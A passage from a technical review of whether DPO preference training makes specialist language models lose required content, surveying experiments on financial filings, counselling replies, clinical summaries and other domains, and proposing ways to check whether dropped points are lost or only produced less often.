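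*Remembered as Brief* (2026) pre-registered predictions about missing critical content but used no preference training, because the suspected cause is a stored user preference. One prediction was that several kinds of cue, including a direct request, would reduce critical content in at least three models. The reduction occurred in all four models in the first run and in all five on a later version of the benchmark. Another prediction, that a stored note describing the user as an expert would increase critical content, failed both times.

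A registered rule protects only the measure it is based on. Before generating any answers, Hak5 committed to publishing a version of *qwen2.5-coder-1.5b-ml-engineer*, a small model for machine-learning code, only if it passed significantly more programming tests than the original model. The published version passed 59 of 133 tests, compared with 42 for the original. On a separate score, of which 55% is coverage of required terms, it was level with the original overall and 0.123 lower on one category of task. Hak5 warns readers about this, but the rule allowed it because it covered only the programming tests. Hak5 used only supervised training, with a single seed.

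Two other projects used preference pairs to try to make a model include more, with opposite results. Shen (2026), in *When SFT and DPO could not teach "don't drop the row"*, tried to train a model to keep every row when cleaning up a spreadsheet. In 80 preference pairs, the chosen answer kept all the rows and the rejected one dropped some. The model soon told the pairs apart perfectly, yet on long tables it kept only 20% of the rows, compared with 25% for the last supervised version. This was one run reported on a personal blog, and the drop may be noise, but there was clearly no gain. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model had stopped writing out its reasoning in 64.5% of answers after supervised training. DPO on pairs that contrasted the reasoning restored it, along with part of the lost benchmark performance. Pairs that favour fuller answers may therefore be a less dependable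 safeguard than the theory suggests.

### The financial-filings experiment

Yuan started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and first did supervised training on 862 examples that GPT-4o-mini had written about US company filings. The examples were analytical answers, calls to software tools, routing labels and reviews of answer quality. Yuan then ran DPO on the resulting model eight times, each with a different random seed. The training used LoRA and changed only 8 of the model's 32 layers.

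The preference data consisted of 647 pairs, 549 of them for training. In the 447 style pairs, the chosen answer was an analysis of roughly 200 words, and the rejected one was the same text cut to about half the length, without its numbers, dates and section references. In the other 200 pairs, both answers were tool calls with identical arguments, but the rejected one called the wrong tool.

The loss differs from ordinary DPO in two ways. If $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ are again the average log-ratios per token for the chosen and rejected answers, then

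$$m = \beta\,(\bar r_w - \bar r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m) - \frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x),$$

where $m$ is the reward gap, $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen answer, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.5. Averaging over tokens prevents the model from separating the style pairs by length alone. The last term, which Yuan calls the retention term, is the supervised term that opposes displacement.

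Yuan tested the supervised copy and the eight trained versions on three tasks with 160 items each:

- **Extraction:** read a passage and return the company's ticker symbol, the section and the filing date.
- **Tool calls:** choose one of eight tools and fill in its arguments.
- **Routing:** sort a question into one of five categories by replying with its label and nothing else.

The preference pairs contained only tool calls. A program scored the answers, so judge error did not affect the scores. Yuan chose the 5-point margin (8 of 160 items) by judgement before the main experiment. As the plan required, each verdict is based on 90% intervals and the number of runs within the margin.

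| Task | Supervised | After DPO | Change | Interval across runs | Interval across items | Runs within 5 points | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 | Yes |
| Tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 | Not shown |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 | No |

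Two of the eight runs repeated pilot runs whose results Yuan had already seen. Without those two, the changes are −0.2, −3.3 and −32.5 points, and all three verdicts stay the same.

Tool calls missed equivalence because one interval extended a third of a point past the margin. Across the eight runs, the model got 45 answers wrong that the supervised copy had got right, and five items accounted for 28 of them. In 35 of the 45, the model called the right tool but gave the wrong ticker. This fits the account that the model learns from the differences within each pair. Within each tool pair, only the name of the tool differed, so the model got no practice in telling a right ticker from a wrong one.

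Routing lost between 17 and 45 points depending on the run, so no run came near the margin.

### When the damage appeared

Yuan also saved copies during training. The table gives the averages over eight runs for routing, where the supervised copy had scored 93.8%.

| Saved copy | Reward gap | Correct | Invalid label | Valid but wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 20 | 0.75 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
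| Steps 24–30 | 1.09 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| Steps 84–98 | 3.12 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| Steps 112–138 | 5.13 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| Step 180 (final) | 6.73 | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

The model lost more than 8 points in the first 20 steps. Yuan started at the full learning rate instead of increasing it gradually, which may have caused some of that loss. The largest drop, 23 points, came between reward gaps of about 1 and 3.

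At that stage, the model failed by inventing labels such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, which resemble the five valid ones. It later did this about half as often, but valid but wrong labels continued to increase, so the small recovery in accuracy came entirely from better formatting. Bad formatting doesn't explain the whole loss, because final accuracy would have been only about 74% even if every invented label had been counted as correct.

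Tool-call accuracy also fell temporarily, averaging about 89% when the reward gap reached 3, nearly 10 points below the supervised copy, before it returned to 95%. A developer who chose a saved copy after seeing the results could therefore report a loss of 10 points or one of 3.5. Yuan had pre-registered the final step for the comparison. The plan also called for saving intermediate copies at fixed steps, but Yuan instead saved them when the reward gap first reached 1, 3 and 5. This departure doesn't affect the final comparison.

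The reward gap grew almost entirely because the rejected answers became less likely. At the end, $\bar r_w$ (chosen) was +0.05 and $\bar r_l$ (rejected) was −14.2, so the typical probability of each token in a rejected answer had fallen by a factor of more than a million. Rejected answers accounted for at least 96% of the gap at every checkpoint. The retention term probably kept the chosen answers about as likely as before, but it did not protect routing, which the pairs did not cover.

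Yuan does not conclude that the suppression caused the damage, because every part of the loss moves the same weights and the reward gap shows only which answers changed in probability. The probabilities of the correct test answers don't establish the cause either. Their log-probabilities fell by 0.15 per token on extraction, 1.04 on tool calls and 1.47 on routing. The fall on routing was only 1.4 times that on tool calls, but the loss of accuracy was more than eight times as large. On extraction, answers with the wrong section or ticker lost 2 to 3.5 times as much log-probability as the correct ones, so the correct answers became more likely relative to those mistakes. Squeezing could produce this pattern if the correct answers were already the most likely.

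Two of Yuan's predictions failed in the main experiment. The first was that all three tasks would stay within 5 points. If they didn't, the plan required reporting each task separately, so that an average would not hide the loss on routing. The second was that, on 98 pairs held back from training, the reward gap would be larger for style pairs than for tool pairs at all four saved copies from a gap of 1 onwards. It was larger at two of them with the compressed 4-bit weights used in training, and at none with the original 16-bit weights. The average gap on the training pairs was 7.1 with the compressed weights and 3.0 with the originals. Reward gaps are therefore comparable only between models with weights in the same number format.

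### A scoring error that looked like lost ability

The pilot's first run understated extraction accuracy because correct answers in a shorter form were marked wrong. Measured accuracy had fallen to 55% by the time the reward gap reached 3, but 69 of the 72 failures were correct answers of this kind, such as "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Yuan added a rule that compares only the section's number and letter, and accuracy rose to 98.1%.

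Yuan froze that rule before the main experiment, where the same thing happened. At a reward gap of 3, mean extraction accuracy over eight runs was 0.616 under strict matching and 0.988 under the new rule. By the end of training, about 9% of answers still had the shorter form. The equivalence margin was 5 points, so strict matching could have reversed the finding of equivalence unless the supervised copy used the shorter form nearly as often.

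*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) describes a similar near miss. A program that accepted only a strict format could not read 13.2% of a DPO model's answers, compared with 2.8% of the supervised model's. A program that matched answers by meaning could not read 0.5% and 0.2%. The strict program failed more often on the DPO model because that model had started to open its answers with different but equivalent words.

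Pre-registration alone doesn't catch scoring errors and might even lock one in. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) registered its scoring rubrics before data collection, but a faulty text-matching pattern still produced a spurious 48-point gap in one score. The error was found only by reading the raw answers beside their marks.

Preference training for tone changes a model's wording on purpose, so a rubric that depends on wording would tend to count those changes as lost content. Any clear wording of the weekly schedule should pass the pharmacists' item, but "take your tablets regularly" should fail, because a patient could follow that advice and still take them every day. The pharmacists could register a few acceptable and unacceptable phrasings for each item. The best source would be answers from a pilot round of preference training, on prompts outside the main test, because the supervised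 model's answers alone wouldn't show the new wording. Yuan's rule is a good example because it is narrow. It allows a missing "Item" or an added section title, but the section number, ticker and date must still be right.

A judge that is too lenient misses omissions. Fox and colleagues examined a judge of clinical notes whose instructions included the line "omissions are NOT errors". With that line, it flagged 16.4% of the notes that had omissions. The figure fell to 13.1% when the line was deleted, but rose to 25.6% with an explicit instruction to report omissions. False alarms stayed at 27 out of 224 throughout. A judge's instructions should therefore state explicitly that a missing point counts against the answer.

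### How far the result applies to prose

Yuan's experiment never scored any prose, so it can't show whether preference training removes content from prose. The style pairs trained the model to write long analyses, but the test tasks required labels, tool calls and three-field records. A wrong routing label is weak evidence about whether a 200-word analysis would still mention the main risk in a filing.

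The chosen answers in the pairs were also the fuller ones, the opposite of what would worry the pharmacists, so the model's prose may well have covered more after DPO than before. Because the rejected answers were both thinner in style and short of facts, it would have been hard to tell which of the two differences caused any change in the prose.

Every run included the retention term, so its effect is unknown. It may have preserved extraction performance or had no effect on it. It may even have hurt routing, since it trains the model further on long analyses, while routing requires only a label. A second set of runs with $\lambda = 0$ would help distinguish these possibilities.

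Yuan suggests that performance drops more on tasks whose format is further from the long prose of the style pairs, but treats this as a pattern in three tasks and not as a cause. Familiarity may also explain the difference, since at least 81 of the 160 extraction items involved a company and section that also appeared in the preference data, whereas the routing items had no such overlap. Another possibility is that DPO mainly eroded what supervised training had recently added. The supervised examples included routing labels and tool calls but nothing in the extraction format, and extraction was the task on which performance held steady. Scores for the general model on all three tasks would help test this, but Yuan used only the supervised copy as a baseline.

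All these results come from one small model, a light form of training, and pairs that a model can easily tell apart. Human preferences are usually less clear-cut, which could mean more displacement.

Another researcher could extend the work to content coverage with fairly little work, because Yuan has released the training data and all 40 copies saved during DPO. Experts would write a rubric for a new set of analytical questions about filings, register it, and apply it to the supervised and final versions. If coverage depends on the content of the pairs, the existing pairs should raise it. New runs on pairs that differ only in tone would then test for unintended loss of coverage.

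## Specialist models compared before and after preference training

Nobody has yet applied a coverage rubric to the filings models, so the closest evidence about prose comes from researchers who compared specialist models with and without preference training for other reasons. What their comparisons can show depends on which model the preference training started from. Some developers fine-tuned a model on example answers and then ran DPO on the result, so the difference between the two versions is the preference-training tax. Others ran supervised fine-tuning and DPO separately on the same general model. Their results show which method produced the better model, but not how DPO would have changed the supervised version. Suppose the pharmacists' supervised model covers 80% of the required points and a separate DPO model covers 76%. If the general model covered 70%, DPO also increased coverage,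 but by less than supervised fine-tuning did.

### Counselling: persistence against attunement

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling for people who are ambivalent about a change, such as drinking less. When a client argues against changing, the counsellor should neither drop the subject nor argue back. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) tested whether training a model to avoid one of these mistakes makes it more likely to make the other.

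The researchers took 452 moments from counselling transcripts in which a client argues against changing, and had language models write the next reply. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3 on two scales. Goal persistence measures whether the reply keeps the change under discussion. Relational attunement measures whether it reflects the client's view and respects their right to decide. The researchers then built three preference datasets with the same chosen replies but different rejected ones. In the first, the rejected replies gave up on the goal (capitulation). In the second, they argued or lectured (confrontation). The third used an even mix of both kinds.

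For the main test, a different judge compared each trained model's replies with the original model's on 142 new client statements. The judge chose the more persistent reply and, separately, the more attuned one. The table shows how often each version of Qwen3-8B won, with 95% intervals in brackets. A win rate of 0.50 means a tie with the original model.

| Version | Persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|
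| Original model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Original model with a written instruction | 0.45 (0.37–0.53) | 0.81 (0.74–0.87) |
| Supervised training on the chosen replies | 0.35 (0.28–0.43) | 0.52 (0.44–0.60) |
| DPO, rejecting capitulation | 0.52 (0.44–0.60) | 0.53 (0.45–0.62) |
| DPO, rejecting both | 0.42 (0.34–0.51) | 0.58 (0.50–0.66) |
| DPO, rejecting confrontation | 0.40 (0.35–0.45) | 0.61 (0.56–0.65) |

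Rejecting confrontation made the model more attuned and less persistent. The interval for persistence in the last row is a little too narrow because it was calculated as if the 426 comparisons from three training runs were independent, but they reuse the same 142 statements. With 142 comparisons, it would run from about 0.32 to 0.48, which still excludes a draw (0.5). Persistence also fell on two other models, to 0.39 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.38 on Llama-3.1-8B. Attunement rose to 0.55 on Llama but did not measurably improve on Qwen2.5, where it was 0.51.

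Rejecting capitulation had no clear effect, probably because the original models rarely capitulated. All three datasets shared the same chosen replies, so the gap between 0.52 and 0.40 must come from the rejected replies. This supports the idea that the content of the pairs determines what a model drops. A lower $\beta$ also made the trade-off between persistence and attunement steeper, as that idea predicts. In a single run at $\beta = 0.05$, persistence fell to 0.26 and attunement rose to 0.73.

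Chen and colleagues blame preference optimisation for the lost persistence, because the written instruction raised attunement without a significant loss of persistence. Two results in the table cast doubt on this. The interval for the instructed model extends down to 0.37, so the data don't rule out a loss as large as DPO's. And the supervised model, which was trained without rejected replies, had the lowest persistence, although its interval overlaps with that of the model trained against confrontation. One possible reason is that the original model averaged 2.92 out of 3 for persistence, so imitating good replies that scored only 2 would have lowered its average.

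Both the supervised and the DPO versions started from the original instruction-tuned model, so none of these figures measures a loss caused by preference training. The written instruction is still a useful comparison for developers because it produced far more attunement than any of the training did, and its measured drop in persistence was no larger than that from DPO against confrontation.

These scores measure the model's conduct, so a reply that asks what the client would like to change about their drinking could score well on both scales without containing any information. But one published example looks like a loss of content. A client says that they have five or six beers over a whole evening and don't drink them quickly. The original model replied that this can still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about that. The model trained against confrontation called it a good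 point and agreed that the way people drink matters more than the total. Its persistence score fell only from 3 to 2, but its reply would have missed an item for the binge-drinking warning on a coverage rubric.

Replies averaged about 50 tokens both before and after training, so the loss did not come from shorter replies. The share of replies with directive phrases such as "you should" fell from 31.0% to 22.1%. In health advice, directives often contain required facts, as in "You should take this once a week", so training against a pushy tone could also remove those facts.

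In another test, Chen and colleagues used only scripted bad replies, which the model would rarely have written itself. The model learned to prefer the good reply in about 80% of the training pairs, but its own replies did not change. This seems to count against squeezing, which should be worst when rejected answers are improbable. However, they took the most likely token at each step, so squeezing could have reduced the variety of sampled replies without changing the ones they tested.

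Persistence was also hard to judge. Three people with counselling training agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (average kappa 0.13), partly because they disagreed about whether pushing a client counts as persistence. Their majority view matched the judge's choice in 76% of the comparisons they decided. The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than its exact size.

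### Clinical summaries: errors removed and content kept

To keep their model from reducing errors simply by saying less, Liu and colleagues also rewarded coverage when they chose pairs of hospital-stay summaries. They sampled eight summaries for each prompt, and a checking model labelled every claim as supported by the patient's records, contradicted by them, or not addressed. They then scored each summary with

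$$U = n_A - 3n_B - 0.5n_C + 0.25\min(n, 12) - \text{penalties},$$

where $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_C$ count the supported, contradicted and unaddressed claims, and $n$ is their total. The $0.25\min(n,12)$ term is the coverage reward, which pays for each checkable claim up to the twelfth. The penalties are for repetition and for template-like text.

Suppose one summary makes 12 claims, 9 supported and 3 contradicted, and another makes only 5, all supported. The long summary scores $9 - 9 + 3 = 3$ and the short one scores $5 + 1.25 = 6.25$. The short summary wins even with the coverage reward, by more than the 2 points Liu and colleagues required for a pair. They would still discard this pair because the summaries differ by seven claims and their limit was six. In this example, this limit protects content more than the reward does. The limit is loose, but in the pairs they kept, the chosen summaries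 had slightly more claims on average than the rejected ones.

The test used 120 prompts from 20 patients whose records were not used for training. The table shows averages per summary, with GPT-4o as the judge. "Best of eight" means that the general model wrote eight summaries and the checking model picked one.

| Version | Contradicted claims | Supported claims | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2.14 | 12.0 | 1,855 |
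| Supervised on the chosen summaries | 2.04 | 12.8 | 1,865 |
| Best of eight | 1.76 | 14.4 | 1,900 |
| DPO | 1.26 | 14.6 | 2,159 |

The DPO version made 0.78 fewer contradicted claims and 1.8 more supported claims per summary than the supervised version. Supported claims and summary length both rose by about 15%. On the 1,000 patients in the locked test, the summaries became slightly shorter after DPO, falling from 153 words to 147. The average number of claims stayed at 10.0, but the share that GPT-4o judged to be supported rose from 81.7% to 85.0%, or from roughly 8.2 claims per summary to 8.5. If coverage means the amount of supported information, it did not fall in either test.

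The blinded ratings are better evidence than these counts of whether the important content survived. Two researchers with experience of medical summarisation compared 50 pairs of summaries, each with one from the general model and one from the DPO version, while referring to the patient evidence. They preferred the DPO version for preserving medically important information in 47 of 100 assessments, preferred the general model in 20, and chose neither in the other 33. Neither researcher was a practising clinician, and they gave an overall verdict instead of checking a list of facts, so they could have missed particular omissions.

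Liu and colleagues also trained models without the coverage reward, the limit on claim counts, or the penalties. In the preference pairs used to train these models, the chosen summaries had on average 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones. The table compares the trained models' results, each averaged over three runs.

| Pairs | Supported claims (GPT-4o) | Share of claims contradicted (GPT-4o) | Duplication score |
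|---|---|---|---|
| With all the controls | 13.1 | 7.4% | 0.018 |
| Without the coverage and repetition controls | 12.4 | 8.6% | 0.090 |
| Chosen and rejected at random | 11.6 | 10.2% | 0.084 |

Removing the controls reduced the number of supported claims by 0.7 per summary, a fairly modest loss. The model still made slightly more than the general model's 12.0, although repetition may have inflated the count. Because the researchers removed several controls together, they can't isolate the effect of the coverage reward.

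The checking model could also cause a loss of coverage that these counts would not reveal. In development tests, only about 29% of its most confident flags for contradicted claims were correct. Liu and colleagues used totals over whole summaries to reduce the effect of random mistakes. But if the checking model regularly flags some kind of true statement, such as one saying that doctors stopped a drug and later restarted it, statements of that kind will appear more often in rejected summaries, and DPO would then train the summarizing model to leave them out.

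### Reframing negative events

In *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite people's explanations of bad events. For example, if someone wrote that a failed exam proves they will never be good at anything, a helpful rewrite would attribute the failure to a temporary and specific cause. The researchers scored rewrites from 1 to 5 on four measures and built preference pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring rewrites of the same text.

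They then trained DeepSeek-R1-8B twice from the same starting point, once with supervised training on the chosen rewrites and once with DPO on the pairs. A separate model, Qwen 3.5-9B, scored the results. Higher scores are better on every measure, including catastrophising, where a high score means the rewrite avoids exaggeration.

| Measure | Original | Supervised | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier explanation of the cause | 4.153 | 4.233 (+0.080) | 4.653 (+0.500) |
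| Avoiding catastrophising | 3.900 | 4.015 (+0.115) | 4.220 (+0.320) |
| Constructive coping | 3.513 | 3.658 (+0.145) | 4.208 (+0.695) |
| Coherence | 4.732 | 4.542 (−0.191) | 4.816 (+0.084) |

Supervised training lowered coherence, while DPO raised it slightly and also did better on the other three measures. Zhou and colleagues credit the restraining effect of DPO's reference model and describe the drop in coherence after supervised training as catastrophic forgetting, a strong term for a fall of 0.19 on a five-point scale. Their explanation is plausible, but the way the preference pairs were chosen may also explain the result. Coherence made up a quarter of the score used to choose the preferred rewrite, so DPO trained the model directly on the difference between more and less coherent text.

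Coping is the measure that depends most on content. A rewrite gets the top mark only if it contains specific, actionable steps tied to the problem, such as making a schedule to update a CV and apply for jobs. DPO therefore seems to have added useful content of a kind that the preference pairs rewarded. In 100 blind comparisons without the scoring guide, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the DPO rewrite 79 times and a human expert preferred it 84 times, so the gain probably isn't just a quirk of one judge.

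None of the four measures specifically checks whether a rewrite keeps the facts of the original event. If somebody wrote that they had failed an exam after working night shifts for a month, a rewrite could omit the night shifts and still be coherent, calm and constructive. A coverage test for this task would list the facts in each original text and check whether the rewrite includes them.

### Supervised versions that developers then trained with DPO

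Three projects took a supervised version of their model, trained it further with DPO, and scored it before and after. The differences in score therefore measure losses from preference training, though mostly in things other than content coverage.

*RLearner-LLM* (2026) comes closest to measuring coverage directly. It compares the supervised and preference-trained versions of three models in five academic domains, including biology, law and medicine. The preference training combined a verifier's judgements with a measure of entailment, which is whether one text logically follows from another. For Qwen3-8B, answer coverage rose by 8 to 29 percentage points in every domain. If that score tracks the points an answer ought to contain, preference training increased the model's content coverage.

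Entailment improved in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and domain. Three of the four exceptions involved Qwen3-8B, whose coverage still rose, so one measure can improve without the other. A developer who tracked only entailment would have missed much of the improvement, and could miss a loss of coverage in the same way. *RLearner-LLM* also describes two earlier versions that used DPO with the verifier alone, on 165 and 458 pairs, and presents them as evidence of an alignment tax that motivated the combined method. The results again appear to depend heavily on what the preference pairs reward.

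*AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that specialises in European Portuguese rather than in a profession. The report gives scores for the model's supervised and DPO versions on more than a dozen tests. The table shows three gains and the three largest losses.

| Test | Supervised | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open exam answers | 62.0 | 66.0 | +4.0 |
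| Multiple-choice exam questions | 63.1 | 68.4 | +5.3 |
| Following instructions | 56.7 | 61.6 | +4.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 58.8 | 52.4 | −6.4 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 50.3 | 47.3 | −3.0 |
| Choosing European over Brazilian wording | 71.4 | 67.1 | −4.3 |

The open exam answers are the most relevant to content coverage. They respond to 336 questions from Portugal's national school exams, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked them with the official rubrics, which specify both the expected content and the quality of the writing. DPO may have improved the writing while the content stayed the same or fell, and the combined score doesn't show whether this happened. A developer could find out by marking the existing answers again using only the content items.

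The 4.3-point fall on the wording test is weak evidence of a decline, because the test has only 70 questions and the fall amounts to three more wrong answers. The loss in mathematics is stronger evidence, but an average can hide it. The mean score on the 11 general tests, which include five of the six in the table, rose by 0.9 points. The mathematics and mixed-reasoning tests both require an exact match with the expected answer, so a change in how the model presented its answers could account for part of these losses, as it did in the filings pilot.

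An earlier preference dataset had also caused declines in mathematics and instruction following. Simplício and colleagues suspected that the reward model, which chose the pairs, favoured answers that ignored the task's constraints. They added pairs aimed at these weaknesses, and the final model improved at following instructions but still got worse at mathematics. For the mathematics pairs, they took the chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Both could have been unfamiliar to the model being trained, which several accounts treat as a risk. But this combination worked best of those they tried, so unfamiliar answers alone may not explain the loss.

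*CantoneseLLM v2* is a clearer case of preference training repairing damage. Its developers first gave a model knowledge of Cantonese and Hong Kong, then merged in weights from another model so it could follow instructions. Supervised training then badly reduced its scores on multiple-choice tests.

| Version | 8-billion model | 30-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Before supervised training | 69.51 | 74.36 |
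| Supervised | 48.99 | 61.90 |
| After DPO | 59.18 | 64.17 |

DPO recovered about half of the smaller model's loss and 18% of the larger model's. The smaller model had often stopped writing out its reasoning, which the supervised data helps explain, since a quarter of its examples contained no reasoning. Before DPO, a quarter of the larger model's answers hit the length limit, often because the model kept rechecking an answer it had already reached. DPO halved that share. The gains therefore seem to come largely from better control of reasoning rather than new knowledge.

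The same DPO training made the models worse at following a simple format. The models were told to answer with only the letter of the chosen option. They did so in 99% of answers before supervised training, 70% after it and 10% after DPO. The developers attribute this to their preference pairs, in which the chosen answer always had to be longer than the rejected one and following instructions was not rewarded.

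They suggest that the scoring program failed to credit some correct answers because it looked for a letter at the start. On 84 questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's accuracy fell from 89.29% to 77.38%, and 29 answers did not start with a letter. But 77.38% of 84 is 65 correct answers, and only 55 answers started with a letter, so the program must have credited at least ten that didn't. An answer could therefore break the format and still get credit, so 10% compliance doesn't mean that the program could read only 10% of the answers.

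On content coverage, the Cantonese results mainly show that training on preference pairs can make a model write more. Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure whether the additional text includes anything a reader needs.

### What specialists lose before preference training

Supervised training alone can cause large losses. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, trained 13 models for customer support without preference training. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores on four public tasks. The last two columns show the scores from training one model on the tasks in the order shown and testing it at the end.

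| Task | General | Trained on this task only | All four in turn | All four in turn, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying what a customer wants | 89.7 | 99.5 | 25.9 | 78.6 |
| Answering questions from help articles | 49.0 | 39.6 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Summarising conversations | 38.2 | 53.0 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| Replying or calling a tool | 29.4 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 39.6 |

After later training, the score on the first skill fell from 99.5 to 25.9. This drop is more than twice the routing loss from preference training in the financial-filings experiment. Both tasks require a label that the later training data did not include. When Laskar and colleagues reversed the order, the model could still identify what customers wanted, but its score on the reply task, now trained first, fell to 27.4. Skills seem to be most at risk when other training follows them, whatever form that training takes. Training on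 all the tasks together largely avoided these losses.

A model trained for one task could also score far below the general model on others. The model trained for replies scored 18.1 on questions about help articles and 14.4 on summaries, compared with 49.0 and 38.2 for the general model.

Question-answering specialists did worse than the general model even on their own task. With full fine-tuning, six of the seven models in the main results lost about 5 to 10 points. The training data for this task were unusually weak, with only 200 simulated examples. The test answers came from experts and differed from the training examples in format and citation style.

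The scores measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so these losses don't necessarily mean that content is missing. A correct answer scores poorly if it uses different words, and an answer that omits a crucial step can still score well if it copies the reference's wording. A model judge's average marks over the three public writing tasks rose from 3.92 to 4.11 out of 5 after specialist training, so the lower scores on questions may partly reflect a change in style.

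Laskar and colleagues found that averaging a specialist's weights with the general model's recovers some lost skills and takes little compute. For Qwen3-8B on the public tasks, this raised scores outside each specialist's own task by 6.9 points on average and lowered scores on its own task by only 0.2 points. A developer could also try averaging the supervised and preference-trained versions, although the customer-support experiments did not test that. The coverage rubric would then show whether omitted points returned, and a behaviour test would show how much of the new tone remained.

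### Direction of change and directness of measurement

Most of these changes match what the preference pairs rewarded. Persistence fell when the pairs rejected pushing, coping improved when they rewarded it, and Cantonese answers grew longer when the chosen answers had to be longer. The loss in Portuguese mathematics fits this pattern less well, because the developers had added pairs to prevent it. Nobody in this group trained a supervised specialist only on tone and then counted the facts it stopped mentioning, so the favourable results don't show what would happen to the pharmacists' model.

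| Direction | Study and comparison | What changed | Was content measured directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Chen and colleagues: general model and DPO version | Less persistence on all three models, more attunement on two | No, conduct |
| Loss | Laskar and colleagues: general and supervised versions, with no preference training | Large losses outside the trained task | No, labels and word overlap |
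| Mixed | Simplício and colleagues: supervised version before and after DPO | Mathematics fell, open exam answers improved | Partly, in rubrics that also mark writing quality |
| Mixed | *CantoneseLLM v2*: supervised version before and after DPO | Accuracy partly recovered, obedience to the answer format fell | No, multiple-choice accuracy and format |
| Held or gained | Liu and colleagues: general model and DPO version, with a separate supervised version | Fewer contradicted claims, as many or more supported ones | Partly, by counting claims and not required points |
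| Gain | Zhou and colleagues: separate supervised and DPO versions of one model | DPO improved all four ratings, supervised training lowered coherence | No, although the coping rating includes some content |
| Gain | *RLearner-LLM*: supervised version before and after DPO | Answer coverage rose in every domain for Qwen3-8B | Yes, with an answer-coverage score |

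## Whether the content is lost or only produced less often

A model that stops mentioning the weekly methotrexate dose after preference training may still be able to state it. One answer per prompt can't show whether training destroyed the model's knowledge that the dose is weekly or made the model mention it less often, for example in half its answers instead of nearly all of them. More prompts give a better estimate of average coverage, but they can't distinguish the two explanations because both lower that average in the same way.

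Developers need to know whether the content is lost or only produced less often, because the remedies differ. An instruction or better preference pairs may restore content that the model produces less often, whereas lost knowledge calls for more training or a reference text that the model can consult. The difference doesn't matter to a patient, who reads only one answer. It is also relevant to the causes, since squeezing would make points that appear in only some answers rarer, and the account that places rarely reinforced behaviour in the small directions of the weight update predicts the same.

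### Pooling several answers

A developer can sample ten answers to the same prompt and count a required point as covered if any of the ten contains it. This gives pooled coverage, which does for required points what sampling coverage (the share of problems a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts) does for problems. If $p_j$ is the chance that a single answer includes point $j$, and the rubric has $m$ points, the expected pooled coverage of $k$ independent answers is

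$$C_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_j)^k\right].$$

With $k=1$, this is ordinary content coverage.

Suppose two preference-trained models answer a prompt with 20 required points, and each covers 60% of them in an average answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Points in every answer | 6 | 11 |
| Points in half the answers | 12 | 2 |
| Points in no answer | 2 | 7 |
| Coverage of one answer | 60% | 60% |
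| Coverage of two pooled answers | 75% | 62.5% |
| Coverage of ten pooled answers | 90% | 65% |

If the supervised version covered 80% of the points in one answer and 90% across ten, Model A has lost 20 percentage points of single-answer coverage but no pooled coverage. Model B has also lost 25 percentage points of pooled coverage. The developer should still compare the lists point by point, since Model A could have dropped the weekly schedule and gained a trivial point without changing its pooled score.

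A model may still be able to produce a point that is missing from ten of its answers. If it includes the point in 5% of answers, there is a 60% chance that all ten will miss it, and it would take 59 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Pooling more answers also gives the judge more chances to credit a point by mistake. A judge that wrongly credits 10% of absent points would credit an absent point at least once in ten answers about 65% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. Model B's pooled coverage would then appear to be 88% instead of 65%, and most of the difference from Model A would disappear. To prevent this, an expert can confirm that each point the judge adds to the pool is present in at least one answer.

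### Asking for the missing point

The developer can also ask the model about the point directly. "How often should this patient take the methotrexate tablets?" is a better question than "Should the patient take the tablets weekly?", because a model that tends to agree could get the second one right just by saying yes. A correct answer shows that the model can state the fact when asked, but not that it would identify the fact as something a new patient needs to hear.

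A third check is to add an instruction to be complete to the prompt, such as "Include everything the patient needs to know to take this medicine safely", without naming any rubric points. Both versions should be tested with the instruction, because it will probably help the supervised version too. Suppose coverage without the instruction is 80% for the supervised version and 60% for the preference-trained one. If the instruction raises these figures to 90% and 88%, the gap was mostly due to the preference-trained version leaving out content it could still produce. If they rise to 90% and 65%, the instruction has not closed the gap. The developer should also check whether the responses keep their warmer tone when the instruction is added.

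Asking for completeness differs from making answers longer, which recovered little of the lost coverage in Lee's image-description models.

Together, the checks can narrow down what happened to a particular point:

| Result | Likely explanation | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Some sampled answers include the point | The model produces it less often | A standing instruction, or preference pairs that favour the point |
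| No sampled answer includes it, but the model states it when asked | The model rarely or never volunteers it | The same |
| Only the supervised version states it when asked | Preference training damaged the knowledge or the model's ability to retrieve it | More training, averaging the two versions' weights, or a reference text |
| Neither version states it when asked | The supervised version probably lacked it already | More training on the subject, or a reference text |

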